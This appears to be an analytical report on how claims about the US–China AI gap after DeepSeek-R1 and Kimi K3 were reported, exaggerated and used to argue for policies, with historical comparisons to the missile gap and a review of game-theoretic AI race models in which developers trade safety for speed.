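On 16 July 2026, Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 still trailed the two best American models. A day later David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, warned Americans that "this is how you lose the AI race". By then the news had spread from Moonshot's table of scores to a public ranking, and then to headlines and stock prices, and some of its qualifications had been dropped. Much the same happened with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, although most of the excitement then was about cost.

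### DeepSeek-R1 and its training cost

DeepSeek published the cost figure in December 2024, in its technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. It multiplied the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure covered only V3's official training, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost only about $294,000. An engineer can use the figure to estimate the cost of renting chips to repeat the final run, but it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek had spent developing the model.

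People mostly dropped these limits once they began comparing DeepSeek with American companies. Fortune (2025) reported estimates that R1 had cost 3 to 5 percent as much to develop as OpenAI's newest reasoning model. OpenAI hadn't published that model's cost, so outsiders couldn't check the ratio. Some people made the opposite mistake. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla claimed in a post that DeepSeek was faking its low cost as "economic warfare", but he gave no evidence.

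DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within a week its free app was first in Apple's App Store. Downloads measure people's interest in trying a model rather than its capabilities. Hetzner (2025) nevertheless wrote in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* that R1 suggested China had caught up with the United States and might be about to overtake it. On Epoch AI's index, R1 was between one and four months behind the American frontier at its release, which was a remarkable result for DeepSeek.

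The phrase in Hetzner's headline came from a post on Sunday 26 January by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and an ally of President Trump. He compared R1 to the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, before the United States had launched one. The comparison treats a company's product as a national achievement and implies that China got there first, although OpenAI had released a better reasoning model, o1, in December. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he had campaigned against restrictive AI rules. Fear of a foreign rival helps that campaign, although his post didn't propose any policy.

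On Monday, Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Its shares fell by almost 17 percent and the Nasdaq index by 3.1 percent. The test scores can't easily explain the timing. R1 had been out for a week and the cost figure for a month, but more people were paying attention by Monday.

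The fall is evidence that investors expected lower profits from selling AI chips, but it doesn't measure how good China's models were. American stocks recovered quickly, according to *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (Towfighi and Isidore, 2026), which reported on another market fall, this time over Kimi K3.

That evening, Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", according to The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek ‘wake-up call’ for US tech giants*. He also called it potentially "very much a positive development", because American companies might find the same solution "instead of spending billions and billions". He was comparing the cost of one training run with the budgets of companies that also pay for research, data centres and serving millions of users. At the same event, House Speaker Mike Johnson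 attacked China over AI, and Axios reported both reactions together in *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025).

The alarm lasted longer than the optimism. Thierer (2025), of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, later told Congress that his "worst fears" had come true with "that AI Sputnik moment". He also said that Trump had called R1 a wake-up call "for our nation", but Trump had said "for our industries". Thierer's account didn't mention that Trump had also welcomed the news.

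By then people were using the release to support opposite proposals. Two articles published on 29 January disagreed about the American export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, wrote that DeepSeek made the controls even more "existentially important than they were a week ago". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

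Amodei kept some of the qualifications. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* reports that he thought many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated", and that he described its model as close to American ones that were seven to ten months older. That comparison was about V3, which partly explains why the gap is so much longer than the one for R1.

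Reactions in Congress also varied. Senator Mike Rounds insisted that the United States was "on the right track", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*.

### Kimi K3: the headlines and the markets

Moonshot had good reasons to exaggerate, since it was looking for customers and planning to sell shares in Hong Kong. Yet it openly acknowledged in its announcement that two rival models were stronger than K3. The most widely repeated result was K3's first place in Arena's front-end coding test.

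Axios began cautiously, writing on 16 July that China "appears to be rapidly erasing" the American lead. It then ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead". A third article, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, said K3 had "all but erased" the lead. All three relied mainly on the same coding ranking. The third also compared the stakes to those of developing the nuclear bomb. It shows signs of haste, such as dating DeepSeek V4 to 2025, although DeepSeek released it in April 2026.

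To show how quickly things had changed, Axios recalled that in April CAISI had put DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind, and said that this lead "may have collapsed". But CAISI hadn't yet tested K3, and comparing an eight-month lag on its tests with first place in a vote on web design can't show how much the gap had shrunk. Still, an urgent headline attracts readers, and few would open an article about the difference between two test suites.

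Six days after the release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". Chow was right to hedge with "seemingly", but "for the first time" is doubtful because, by one way of matching dates on Epoch AI's index, R1 was only five weeks behind in January 2025. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, had just released one of the models Chow credited with narrowing the gap. The newspaper disclosed this.

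On Friday 17 July, Taiwan's main index lost more than 6 percent, Japan's market lost 4 percent, and the Nasdaq was down 2 percent shortly after it opened. NeuronFeed, a technology news site, puts the Nasdaq's fall that day at 1 percent. Towfighi and Isidore list several other reasons for investors to sell, none of them related to K3. Oil prices were rising after American attacks in Iran, shares in the chip company Micron had already fallen sharply since June, and shares in Google's parent company had dropped the day before on reports that it was delaying a flagship model.

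Bloomberg reported that shares in two of Moonshot AI's Chinese rivals fell much further than the American indexes, with Z.ai losing 28 percent and MiniMax 16 percent. This doesn't fit a story about one country beating another, because if investors had thought China was winning, they should have wanted to own Chinese AI companies. They seem to have concluded that K3 would take customers from other developers, wherever they were based.

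Gavin Baker, an investment manager, made a similar distinction. He called K3 an "inflection point" that was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for almost everyone else, including American chip makers and electricity companies, because cheaper models would increase demand for what they sell.

### Kimi K3: the officials

In a post on 17 July, reported in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks was more careful about the evidence than about his conclusion. He noted that a Chinese model had taken first place in front-end coding for the first time and was "at or near the frontier" on other benchmarks. He then blamed bans on new data centres and proposals for the government to approve models before release. K3's scores can't support that explanation. The United States had no general system of federal approval in July, so such a system can't have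 slowed K3's competitors.

Other commentators drew other conclusions from the same release. According to TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”*, the investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks but added that American immigration policy was scaring away talent. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate. He pointed to a forecast that American cloud companies would spend about $1 trillion in 2027, eight times as much as their Chinese counterparts.

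Within a week, Trump had threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). China's government called the threats "technological bullying". Moonshot's head of business sales, Huang Zhenxin, said that K3's gains came from the company's own design and not from distilling existing models, according to *中国AIへの批判は発展を止められない*, a Chinese commentary carried by AFPBB News.

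On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of K3's hacking ability. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reported on 25 July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, had publicly cited the assessment, and that Sacks had backed him in a post saying the panic over Kimi had to stop. Sacks wrote that American models were still ahead, and further ahead if the companies' unreleased models were counted.

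Sacks was probably right that American models were ahead, but a hacking test couldn't show this for AI in general. Counting only one side's unreleased models makes the gap look larger than a fair comparison would. He also changed the measure, writing that revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic was the best sign of who was leading the market.

Sacks supported the same policy both times. In mid-July he cited K3's success as a reason for the United States to avoid new rules, and about a week later he cited K3's weakness as evidence that Trump's light regulation was working. He could consistently reply that new evidence had arrived, and that light rules both created the lead and are needed to keep it. But if a small gap and a large one both support light regulation, the case for it doesn't depend on the size of the gap, and assessing it requires evidence about how regulation affects AI companies.

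Lutnick had used a CAISI report in the same way before. When CAISI found in 2025 that American models beat DeepSeek's on 19 benchmarks, he thanked Trump for his AI Action Plan and wrote that DeepSeek "lags far behind", according to Tom's Hardware. The plan can't have contributed much to GPT-5, one of the leading American models at the time, because the White House published the plan in July 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the model. Lutnick also wrote that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", a conclusion that would help American companies sell abroad.

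Some coverage became more sober once the cyber results were out. The South China Morning Post had reported a lead of weeks, but its later article *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) said the results challenged Washington's anxiety. Other coverage became too dismissive of K3, which was still a strong model at four or five months behind the best in the world. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* called it "kind of 'meh'" after a week and said that developers can fairly easily cheat on benchmarks. That is true of public benchmarks in general, but the article gives no evidence that Moonshot cheated.

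The claim of a Chinese lead also persisted after K3 fell in the rankings. On 15 September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press article, reported that K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, "indicating China's AI lead is fluid". K3 had been behind two American models even at its peak, so China had not been leading on that index. The rest of the article's headline was "China closes the technology gap with the US", which does not claim a lead.

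### What Chinese state media made of it

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted the Axios headline as an example of foreign exaggeration in its editorial *Why have China’s large AI models taken the world by storm*. The editorial said that China had not reached "comprehensive superiority" and that the United States still had major advantages in closed models, chips and talent. The newspaper suspected that talk of China defeating America could serve as a pretext for tighter chip embargoes.

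This modesty was useful too. If China is close behind and shares its models freely, foreign customers have a reason to use them, and Washington has less reason to act than if China had won. But the newspaper also claims in the editorial that American restrictions have only sped up Chinese innovation, which makes it hard to see why it worries about more of them.

By October, Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap had fallen to about 3 percent, and China Daily put the narrowing in its headline. But the article also quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, who said Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. The computer scientist Tang Jie said China still had to catch up in advanced chips and basic AI design. These qualifications appear well below the headline, as they do in the Axios article.

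### One gap, many uses

American developers can cite a narrow American lead to ask for different policies. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed the lead was small and shrinking, and asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic's chief executive had used DeepSeek's success to argue for stricter chip controls, which would restrain his Chinese competitors more than his own firm. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* reports that a Bloomberg columnist called K3 a possible "gift" to American AI companies because it strengthened their case against regulation.

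Chip makers want to sell to both sides. After R1, Nvidia praised DeepSeek's "excellent AI advancement", said that its work was "fully export control compliant", and added that running such models takes large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia was answering both investors who feared lower demand and anyone who might blame its sales to China. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that the United States should win over developers worldwide, which for Nvidia means selling them chips.

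The table sets some of these claims beside the aims they served:

| Who and when | View of the gap | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | DeepSeek close in some respects, but its threat overstated | Stricter chip controls |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | American lead small and shrinking | Fewer state AI laws |
| Lutnick, autumn 2025 | DeepSeek far behind | Credit for Trump's AI plan |
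| Huang, November 2025 | China "nanoseconds" behind | Wider sales of American chips |
| Sacks, 17 July 2026 | The United States could lose | Light regulation |
| Sacks, about a week later | The United States still ahead | Light regulation |
| Global Times, July 2026 | China not ahead overall | No new chip restrictions |
| Khanna, August 2026 | China perhaps 3–6 months behind | More public testing by CAISI |

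A claim can be true even if the speaker has an interest in making it. Khanna cited a gap of three to six months to argue that CAISI should keep studying how Chinese models might manipulate the information they give users, and that range fits the evidence on K3 well. It is more useful to ask whether a speaker would have said something different if the gap had been different. Sacks's two posts suggest he might not have changed his advice.

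Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Examples include Moonshot's admission that K3 trailed two rivals and the remark by OpenAI's Dean Ball that distillation couldn't explain K3's performance. Ball was generally critical of Chinese models, and Global Times' *Chinese AI company's success rattles OpenAI executive* attacked him for it, so his remark about distillation is fairly good evidence of what he believed.

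Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thought Chinese developers' progress could win them a larger share of the world market. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, in the 30 days to early October, with about 85 trillion tokens.

Qian suggests why the idea that China is winning persists even when benchmarks show its models months behind. She argues that people who fear losing a race look for other evidence, such as China's supply of electricity or engineers, and treat these resources as if they were finished AI systems. She notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. She also says that people mistake government ambitions for achievements. Her essay is an interpretation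 based partly on conversations in Washington, so it can't show how common this thinking is, but her explanation fits the way Sacks moved from test scores to revenue.

### Whether releases increase talk of a race

Whether race language in AI coverage is increasing depends on how it is measured. *Mainframes*, a 2020 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number of articles describing AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell.

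The number of articles that describe AI as a competition can rise while their share of AI coverage falls. Suppose 100 of 500 articles about AI describe a competition in one year, and 200 of 2,000 do so a few years later. The number has doubled, but the share has fallen from 20 to 10 percent. The number is more useful for judging how often the public hears about a race, while the share is needed to tell whether journalists have become more likely to describe AI that way.

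*Mainframes* came out years before R1 and K3, so it can't show what effect either had. A researcher could measure such effects by comparing the share of AI articles that mention a "race", an "arms race" or "Sputnik" in the month before and the month after each major release. American releases of similar importance would serve as a comparison. If race language rose as much after those, the nationality of the developer wouldn't be the cause. The researcher would have to separate journalists' own words from those of the officials they quote, and could also run the same comparison on speeches in Congress.

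Other events would still make it hard to tell how much a model release adds to talk of a race. The Trump administration unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, the same week DeepSeek released R1. K3's release coincided with a speech by Xi Jinping at a major AI conference in Shanghai and a dispute in Washington about regulation. Officials also talk about a race when no Chinese company has released anything. The White House would have called its 2025 plan "Winning the Race" with or without K3.

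Without a count of this kind, the idea that announcements produce race stories is a hypothesis. R1 and K3 support it, because politicians named both models within days and drew conclusions about national competition from them. But people remember these two releases because of the reaction to them. A fair test would include the Chinese models that performed well and attracted little attention. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be one, since it came as close to the frontier as most of its predecessors but drew far less attention than K3. Announcements seem more likely to add to a story that officials and companies already tell than to create it.

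### The missile gap

Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik is apt in a way he may not have intended. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, many American politicians and journalists came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, which they called the "missile gap".

In August 1958, a US intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The figure was based on what Soviet factories could build if the government made it a priority, but in public debate it easily became a prediction of what the Soviet Union would have. Senator John F. Kennedy warned of a missile gap that same month and made it a theme of his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

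American spy satellites then began to photograph Soviet territory. In September 1961, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for these missiles at 10 to 25, and later accounts suggest that as few as four were in service. The United States already had several dozen, so the gap was in America's favour.

Many people had gained from the error. It gave Kennedy a powerful argument against his opponents, who were in office, and it gave the Air Force and its suppliers a reason to ask for more missiles. As late as June 1961, Air Force intelligence thought the Soviet Union had about 120 launchers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought it had only a few. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the error let him threaten other countries with weapons he didn't have.

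The correction didn't reverse the build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the supposed gap wasn't its only reason.

The closest resemblance to AI is that people dropped the qualifications. They treated an estimate of what the Soviet Union could build as a forecast, much as they later treated the cost of one training run as the cost of a model. Some of the best evidence was also secret in both cases. President Eisenhower had spy plane photographs that gave him reason to doubt the gap, but he couldn't publish them. Sacks's claim about what American companies have in their laboratories is hard for outsiders to check.

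In other respects the comparison is poor. Missiles can be counted, but a model's capability can't be, and estimates of it depend on the tests used. Outsiders can test a Chinese model as soon as they can download it, which makes a pure bluff like Khrushchev's difficult. Chinese state media also played down the claim that China was ahead, whereas Khrushchev encouraged the belief that the Soviet Union was.

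The claim that K3 had erased the American lead differs from the missile gap most in the size of the error. It exaggerated real progress, since K3 was closer to the frontier than DeepSeek V4 Pro had been in April, whereas the missile gap had the wrong country in front. There is a good deal of evidence that the Chinese models work, which makes it hard to dismiss worries about Chinese AI as another missile gap.

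### When alarm is justified

People have underestimated rivals too. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A government that had waited for proof of a Soviet bomb before preparing for one would have been caught unprepared about four years earlier than it expected.

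Some early estimates of the American lead in AI were also much too high. Chow recalls that some experts in late 2022 thought American technology was at least three years ahead, and DW mentions a lead of up to five years. A Chinese model passed GPT-4 only 14 months after OpenAI released it. Those who called R1 a wake-up call may have exaggerated, but they were right that a lead of several years no longer existed.

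Some dangers also don't depend on who is ahead. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could, at least occasionally, attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, and anyone with enough computing power can now run it. Semafor, which was unimpressed by K3, still expected that hackers could do serious damage with later open models. A hospital with poor security has reason to worry about such attacks even if every Chinese model stays five months behind the best American one.

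## Whether belief in a close race makes rivals take more risk

A developer that believes a rival is close behind has a reason to cut short its safety tests, and its government has a reason to drop rules that might slow it down. If they act on those reasons, exaggerated claims about a race can do harm. Researchers have studied this mainly with mathematical models of how rivals with given aims would behave. There is less evidence about what real developers and governments have done.

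### The model in "Racing to the precipice"

An early model comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that later appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the model describes them with these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ (mu).
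- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, or how much each team minds a rival's success.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

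A team can gain at most one point by skimping on safety. Skimping often changes who wins if μ is small, but rarely does if μ is large, because differences in capability then usually matter more than that point.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They find it under three conditions:

| What each team knows | Safety in equilibrium (at most 1) |
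|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | μ ÷ (*en*) for every team |
| Only its own capability | *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Every team's capability | Δ ÷ *e* for the leading team, where Δ is its lead over the second |

The last formula, for public information, comes from the second team's choice. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ ÷ *e*. The leader does best at this level of safety, because taking more precautions would give the second team a reason to overtake it, and taking fewer would add unnecessary risk.

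### A small lead and a large one

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and μ is 2. The leader's capability is 1.5. Its rival's is either 1.4, which gives the leader a small lead of 0.1, or 0.6, which gives it a large lead of 0.9. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.9 | Average over all possible pairs of teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
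| Only its own | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 90% | 10% | 42% |

When the teams know only their own capabilities, the leader can't tell whether its lead is small or large, so it chooses a safety level of 0.75 in both cases.

When rivals know each other's capabilities, a small lead, such as 0.1, is very dangerous. If the leader took every precaution, it would score 0.5, and the rival could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.9. Each would then keep lowering its safety in response to the other, until the leader's safety had fallen to 0.1 and its score had risen to 1.4. The rival could match that score only by taking no precautions at all, and its victory would then certainly be a disaster. With a lead of 0.9, the leader can stop lowering its safety at 0.9.

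Knowing each other's capability therefore makes the race safer when the lead is large and much more dangerous when it is small. In this example, it raises the risk on average. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When they also know each other's, the winner will have taken large risks whenever the two teams are close in capability, which happens more often than both being weak. With μ at 4, the average risk falls to 8 percent when teams know only their own capability, but only to 23 percent when they also know each other's.

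More information can also lower the risk. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the average risk is 42 percent when both teams know everything and 56 percent when each knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge such cases, although they write in their conclusion that more information increases the risk.

Extra competitors raise the risk when information is public. In the first example, the average risk rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five. The leading American AI companies also compete with one another, so they would have reasons to hurry even if no Chinese company were close.

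In all three conditions, whatever the teams know is true. But the same reasoning suggests that a false belief in a close race could make the leader take more risk. If the leader with a lead of 0.9 thought its lead was only 0.1, it would choose a safety level of 0.1 and run a 90 percent risk of disaster instead of 10 percent. This is the strongest theoretical reason to worry about headlines that exaggerate how close a rival is.

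### When the leader can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a state with a higher net score is only more likely to win:

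chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × (*k*_A − *k*_B)))

Here *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, exp is the exponential function, and *m* is "decisiveness", or how much a lead raises the chance of winning. If A's *k* is 0.1 higher than its rival's, A wins 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 percent when *m* is 10 and 99 percent when *m* is 50.

This change alone alters the effect of information. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so both states are careful even if they know they are level. When decisiveness is extremely high, the model gives the same results as the earlier one. In one calculation, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is above that.

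The switch happens because close rivals respond most to changes in decisiveness. If two states know they are equally capable and luck begins to matter more, each gains less from cutting corners, so both quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability has less reason to change, because it doesn't expect its rival to be so close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests, like the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. This version seems closer to AI, since several companies train and release powerful models, and an accident at any of them could harm everyone.

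It is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. New AI models are mostly improvements on earlier ones, which suggests high decisiveness. But the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that there is a finish line and points out that Chinese developers would probably follow an American breakthrough closely, as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. If so, a small lead might not stay valuable for long.

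Rivals in AI also know more about each other than some race models assume and less than others do. They can learn a good deal from benchmark scores and downloadable AI models, but they know less about what the other side hasn't released. So we can't tell from the race models whether publishing a careful comparison of two countries makes a race safer. It probably does if the comparison corrects an exaggerated fear, but it could do harm if it shows that the countries are level when both think a small lead would be decisive.

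In other models, a larger gap doesn't always reduce the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that a larger gap lowers the risk when rivals are not very hostile but raises it when they are. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader can share some discoveries if the laggard agrees to stay away from a dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, whether the two can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap.

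### From models to history

These results follow from the models' assumptions, which may not match how governments or companies behave. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their predictions with several historical cases.

The race for the atomic bomb is the most detailed example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more certain that a bomb was possible. The United States then spent heavily on the project and carried out the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely, but some remained worried until the test was over.

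Fear of Germany was clearly one motive for building the bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. But Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the project kept taking risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war. Belief in a close rival therefore can't explain all of the risk-taking.

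Two other cases differ in whether a close rival was visible. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, and no rival joined it in a race.

These cases fit the model but are weak tests of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues use one case for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (public or private), and they already knew how each case had turned out. Some cases also don't measure risk. For example, a faster satellite programme shows that the United States hurried, but not that it accepted a greater risk of disaster.

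### The security dilemma and the language of a race

In the race models, rivals know what the other side wants, and the danger comes from the value of winning. In a 1978 article, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", the political scientist Robert Jervis described a danger that can arise even when nobody wants to win. A state that arms only to protect itself may make its neighbours feel less safe. If they arm in response, all of them can end up less secure. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

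AI clearly has the second of these features, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or help an attacker break in. Restrictions on chip exports are just as ambiguous, because the US government can see them as a precaution while the Chinese government sees them as an attempt to hold China back.

If the danger comes from a security dilemma, rivals' beliefs about each other's intentions matter as much as the gap between their models. Two countries with equally good models could relax if each knew the other wasn't seeking dominance. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, by contrast, two equal teams with high enmity would still skimp on safety.

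Language can also affect intentions. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race. The dangers they consider include weaker safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict, and they look for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. An article publicised by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) went further, arguing that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race rather than falling behind.

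Talk of a race could produce a real one. Officials in one country announce that they are in a race and remove rules to win it. Officials in the other country hear this, conclude that restraint would leave them exposed, and speed up too. Their response gives the first country better evidence of a race than it had at the start.

Some evidence supports one of these steps. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the China researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This single remark doesn't show that any Chinese policy changed. Transformer also mentions reports that the two governments were considering official talks on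 AI, so race language hasn't ruled out cooperation.

### How Chinese officials and developers describe the contest

In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the best-known account of the race was largely untrue. He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They said that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, and that the country's leaders hadn't made it a national target. They saw a race to AGI among American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". Ó hÉigeartaigh has also called the idea of a race to permanent dominance a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

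Chinese policy documents mostly support this. The government's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for AI, aims to spread the technology through the economy and doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one national project, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require.

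Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also point to Chinese work on safety. A 2024 resolution by the Communist Party leadership proposed a system for overseeing AI security. In February 2025, Chinese researchers and policy specialists, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. That summer, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan that called for international cooperation on AI.

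Chinese developers have more ambitious goals than those set out in these documents. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for AGI research in Beijing, thinks AGI must be able to interact with the physical world.

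This evidence is limited because published plans can't rule out a secret programme, and low spending may reflect a shortage of advanced chips rather than a lack of interest. China has also officially aimed since 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's article isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, because its author drew on a paper the two were writing together.

The evidence counts against the claim that the Chinese state is making an all-out effort to reach AGI first. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. But commercial competition is real, and Chinese companies have kept releasing models only months behind the best American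 ones.

### The case that the United States must win

People who think the race is real have several replies. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that allied democracies advance quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. His argument depends on what the Chinese government could do with such AI, so it doesn't assume that Beijing is aiming for AGI now.

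Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in an essay the same year that the Chinese Communist Party would later start taking AGI seriously. If he is right, China's present plans offer little reassurance, because the United States might need years to build enough data centres and power stations to respond. But evidence about China's current aims can hardly count against his prediction, which weakens his argument. Soon after the essay, he also started an investment fund that buys shares in chip, energy and data-centre companies, which would profit if governments took his advice.

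To David Sacks, winning the AI race means that the world runs on American technology instead of China's. That contest does exist, and it has little to do with which country reaches AGI first. But it is a contest for customers, so the argument that the winner will gain permanent military dominance doesn't apply.

Some scholars think faster AGI development could reduce danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps writes about how faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage.

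The race models show that rivals can end up in a very dangerous position together, but not that one of them should hold back alone, so they don't refute the people who want to win. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.1, suppose the leader publicly commits to total safety. The rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.9, and the risk of disaster falls from 90 percent to a little over 10. A neutral outsider would welcome this, but the leader would not, because with enmity at 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. So the disagreement is partly about how bad a rival's victory would be, which is an assumption of the model.

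### Decisions in which someone cited a rival

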